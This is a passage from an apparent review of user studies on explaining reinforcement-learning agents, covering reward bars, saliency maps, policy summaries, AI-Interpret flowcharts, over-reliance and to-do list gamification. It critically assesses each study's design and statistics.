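The supplement compares the trees with two other kinds of network. One scores each task separately, and people were not significantly slower with it than with a tree (p = 0.37), although they made more mistakes. Some of the trees' speed advantage may therefore disappear when a network considers one task at a time.

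The exact p-values are less reliable than the direction of the results. The supplement reports 35 responses, but its three groups add up to 40. Each person was also in only one group, but the supplement compares models across groups with paired tests, which assume that the same people used both models. The overall result still agrees with the much larger study by Slack and colleagues.

Anderson and colleagues set a harder task in 2019. Instead of seeing the whole model, as the earlier students had, people had to predict an agent's next choice from explanations of its previous ones. The study recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game, and at each of 14 decision points it had to attack one of four areas of the map. Participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw reward bars, which show how much reward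 of each type the agent expects from each action. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and no explanation was best throughout.

| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the control group predicted correctly |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group did best, and the group with both explanations did worst |
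| 4, 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing |

At decision point 6, a participant in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some participants who were given both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often, with 17 timeouts compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

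At decision point 10, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted this choice incorrectly. Some people who had also seen saliency maps predicted it correctly because they had noticed how much the agent's own health mattered.

The results at decision point 4 are less clear. Of the 19 people who predicted correctly, 68 per cent had seen reward bars, compared with about half of all participants. This difference could easily be due to chance.

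These results suggest that researchers should test explanations separately on easy and contested choices, as they should fidelity. If they average the two, a benefit on one kind of choice can cancel out harm on the other.

### Judging what the policy values

At the end, the same participants described the agent's method in writing. The explanations improved these descriptions, although they had not made people better at predicting the agent's choices. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The reported statistics imply that the explanations accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores across these two groups. Across all four groups, seeing reward bars accounted for about 5 per cent (p = 0.012) and seeing saliency maps for about 2 per cent (p = 0.086).

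Reward bars also helped some people find a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still included those penalties. Of the roughly 60 participants who saw reward bars, eight pointed this out, and no one who hadn't seen them did.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people to say, for each pair of goals, which one an agent put first or whether it was indifferent. One such pair was driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents.

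Participants saw either a HIGHLIGHTS summary, which selects situations where the choice matters most, or a random sample of situations. Half the groups also saw reward bars. The bars significantly improved people's judgements in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS did better than random situations only for Pac-Man, and adding it to reward bars did not significantly improve judgements overall in either study.

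The summaries may have helped when two priorities were close. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two such comparisons.

| Comparison | Random situations | HIGHLIGHTS | Random situations with bars | HIGHLIGHTS with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving agent: speeding up or changing lanes | 18 | 26 | 44 | 55 |
| Pac-Man agent: eating ghosts or normal pills | 12 | 30 | 20 | 31 |

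The confidence intervals for 44 and 55 per cent overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. Even with both explanations, only about half the participants judged the driving agent correctly, and fewer than a third judged the Pac-Man agent correctly.

The experiment may also overstate how much reward bars help. Groups with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups. Septon and colleagues also used the Pac-Man agents' Q values to help decide which answers were correct, and the bars display those same values, so the task partly tested whether people could read a bar chart. The researchers acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

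A bar can be tall because a goal offers many small rewards, even if designers didn't give that goal a high weight. In Pac-Man, a normal pill is worth 1 and a ghost at least 20, but the maze has so many pills that an agent trained on the unweighted rewards concentrates on them. A scheduler's throughput bar could similarly be tall because many jobs are waiting. The bar would show the dispatcher the scheduler's expected reward, but she would need the reward for a single job to judge how much weight one job gets relative to another.

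### Relying on the policy when it is right

Appropriate trust means accepting a policy's good choices and overruling its bad ones, while over-reliance means accepting the bad ones too. Suppose a scheduler makes 80 good choices and 20 bad ones, and whenever a dispatcher overrules a choice, she turns a bad one into a good one or a good one into a bad one.

| Dispatcher (invented) | Good choices accepted | Bad choices accepted | Good outcomes |
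|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
| With explanations | 79 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 80 |

With explanations, the number of good outcomes rises from 76 to 80, but the dispatcher accepts 95 per cent of the bad choices instead of 40 per cent. The dispatcher would do just as well by approving everything unread. If a study reports only the average outcome, the explanations appear to help, and readers can't see that the dispatcher now rejects fewer bad choices.

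Readable rules carry this risk too, because a dispatcher may approve a bad choice because its explanation is correct. For example, a rule may put task A first because A's owner overstated its waiting cost.

The studies by Paleja, Anderson and Septon did not let participants accept or overrule the agent's choice, so they can't show whether explanations led to appropriate trust. Paleja and colleagues argue that readable trees can make an agent more trustworthy because people can check the trees, but they measured ratings, speed and correctness rather than trust.

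Septon and colleagues came closest by asking people to rate their confidence in their answers and their satisfaction with the explanations. In the driving study, people without reward bars made more mistakes, but neither rating differed between the groups. In the Pac-Man study, people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos judged the agents less accurately than people who saw reward bars, but were about as satisfied. Satisfaction with an explanation is therefore a poor measure of whether people should rely on it.

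To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include choices they know are bad, explain them as convincingly as the good ones, and record how often people overrule each kind.

### How AI-Interpret writes a rule for people

An explanation can also help people who make the choices themselves. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents AI-Interpret, a method that turns a policy into a short flowchart for people to follow.

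They tested it on a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths, each three steps long. The tree has 12 places with hidden rewards or penalties, and the player can pay $1 to reveal one before choosing a path. A policy for this game decides which place to inspect next and when to stop. AI-Interpret works as follows:

1. Run the policy and record its inspections. The experiments used 64 runs.
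2. Describe each inspection by its answers to 14,206 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place is on the highest level among those not yet seen.
3. Group inspections with similar answers and discard very small groups.
4. Search for a short logical rule that fits the remaining inspections.
5. Simulate the rule and accept it if it earns about 70 per cent or more of the policy's return. If several rules perform about equally well, keep the one with the fewest questions.
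6. If no rule passes, remove the group that is hardest to describe and try again.

Unlike ordinary distillation, AI-Interpret ignores some of the policy's behaviour in its last step if that makes a short and profitable rule possible. The omission matters little if people use the rule in place of the policy. On 12 versions of the task, AI-Interpret found an acceptable rule in every run, while the same rule search without the grouping succeeded in only 27 per cent of runs.

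The process is partly manual. The researchers wrote the vocabulary for the questions, translated the rules into plain English and revised the wording after pilot tests. They calculated the original policies exactly by dynamic programming, although AI-Interpret can also be applied to policies learned by trial and error.

One flowchart is for a version of the game where the last step matters most and is worth −48, −24, 24 or 48. A player following it inspects places at the ends of the paths until one shows 48, then stops inspecting and moves. If the third inspection shows 48, the expected score is 48 − 3 = 45, since unseen places are worth zero on average. Inspecting another end would lower the score by 1 and couldn't reveal anything higher.

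### Did the flowcharts improve decisions?

Skirzyński and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of three versions of the game, with 157, 146 and 119 online participants after exclusions. Each person played ten test rounds, with or without the flowchart on screen. The table gives expected scores, with medians for the human players. The last column, calculated from the reported test statistics, is the chance that a randomly chosen player with the flowchart did better than one without it. It would be 50 per cent if the flowchart made no difference.

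| Where rewards vary most | Optimal policy | Flowchart followed exactly | People with flowchart | People without | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 36.80 | 33.25 | 66% |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.45 | 22.85 | 55% |
| Equally at every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 6.20 | 4.00 | 69% |

The improvement was significant in the first and third versions (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p = 0.14). When the first step matters most, people's habit of checking immediate rewards already works well, so the flowchart can't help as much. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

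In the third version, simplifying the policy into a short flowchart reduced the score from 9.33 to 7.03. People's mistakes in following the flowchart reduced it by only another 0.83, to 6.20. A longer flowchart might recover some of the 2.30 points lost by simplification, but people would probably make more mistakes with it.

The control group earned a bonus for a high score, while the flowchart group earned one for following the flowchart. The bonus for scores can't explain why the flowchart group scored higher, but the experiments don't show whether people would choose to follow a flowchart if their pay depended on results. Even when paid to follow it, only 48, 37 and 25 per cent of players in the three versions did so in more than 80 per cent of their inspections.

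In a fourth experiment, with 440 people after exclusions, flowcharts did better than feedback in the same two versions, with no significant difference in the other (p = 0.94). The feedback showed players whether their first move was right and made them wait after a mistake. This was a fairly weak comparison because the feedback didn't cover players' inspections, which the flowcharts are about.

People can also learn a strategy from examples. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) reports two experiments in which a few demonstrations of the optimal strategy significantly improved people's decisions. Teaching a strategy may therefore not require a written rule, although people still need one to check the strategy before using it.

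Flowcharts may help experienced schedulers less than they helped these players. The players were new to a game with 12 hidden values, and they gained most where their intuition was poor. A scheduler who has run a factory for years may already have good habits, as the players did when the first step mattered most. To find out, a researcher could first write down the scheduler's own rule. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) adapted AI-Interpret to describe people's strategies from their clicks. The descriptions were about as understandable as those researchers had written by hand, but the four strategies the method found covered only half of the relevant cases.

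### Choosing projects and ordering to-do lists

The same research group later moved closer to real choices between tasks. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, studied how a manager should choose one of several projects when expert advice costs money. The final choice uses a readable priority score, a weighted sum of each project's ratings. The difficult part is deciding which expert to ask about which project, and when to stop asking. They judge a strategy by

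E[R] − λE[N],

where R is the value of the chosen project, N the number of questions asked and λ the cost of a question.

Their algorithm picks the question that would most improve the choice, after subtracting the cost of asking, if the manager had to decide right after the answer. Suppose Project P has an expected score of 6 and Project Q has 5. One expert's answer would change Q's score to 3 or 7 with equal probability. The manager would stay with P if Q's score fell to 3 and switch to Q if it rose to 7, for an average of 6.5 instead of 6. The answer is worth 0.5, so the manager should ask the expert if asking costs less than that. An answer that could only move Q's score to 4.5 or 5.5 would be worth nothing, because the manager would choose P either way.

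A computer tutor taught the resulting strategy to about 100 people. Heindrich and Lieder compared them with two control groups on realistic problems modelled on a decision a financial institution had faced, and report that the tutor significantly improved people's decision strategies. Of the studies covered here, this is the closest to a test of how people prioritise tasks, but it tested the effect of training people in what to ask. It doesn't show whether people would choose better after reading an explanation of a policy's own choice.

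The group's method for to-do lists, described in *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020), gives each task points that reflect its long-term value, so an important but tedious task can outrank a pleasant one. Users enter their goals with values and deadlines, and estimate how long each task will take. The method multiplies these estimates by 1.39 because people tend to underestimate durations.

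Calculating the points exactly quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. Each task can be finished or unfinished, so a list of 20 tasks has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. Stojcheski and colleagues therefore plan on two levels, first choosing among goals and then among the tasks within a goal. With five goals of four tasks each, this leaves 2⁵ + 5 × 2⁴ = 112 states. *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to lists too long to finish, where the user also has to decide what to leave out.

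The points show a user what to do next but not why, much like a Q value. If a tax return is worth 80 points and an email 20, the user can't tell whether the tax return ranks higher because of its deadline, its value or the other tasks that depend on it. The evaluations are computational. Stojcheski and colleagues examined the points for an example list and measured the software's speed and reliability, while Consul and colleagues compared their results with exact solutions. Testing whether the points help people choose would require a trial that compares the value of the work finished by users who see the points with that of users who see a plain list.
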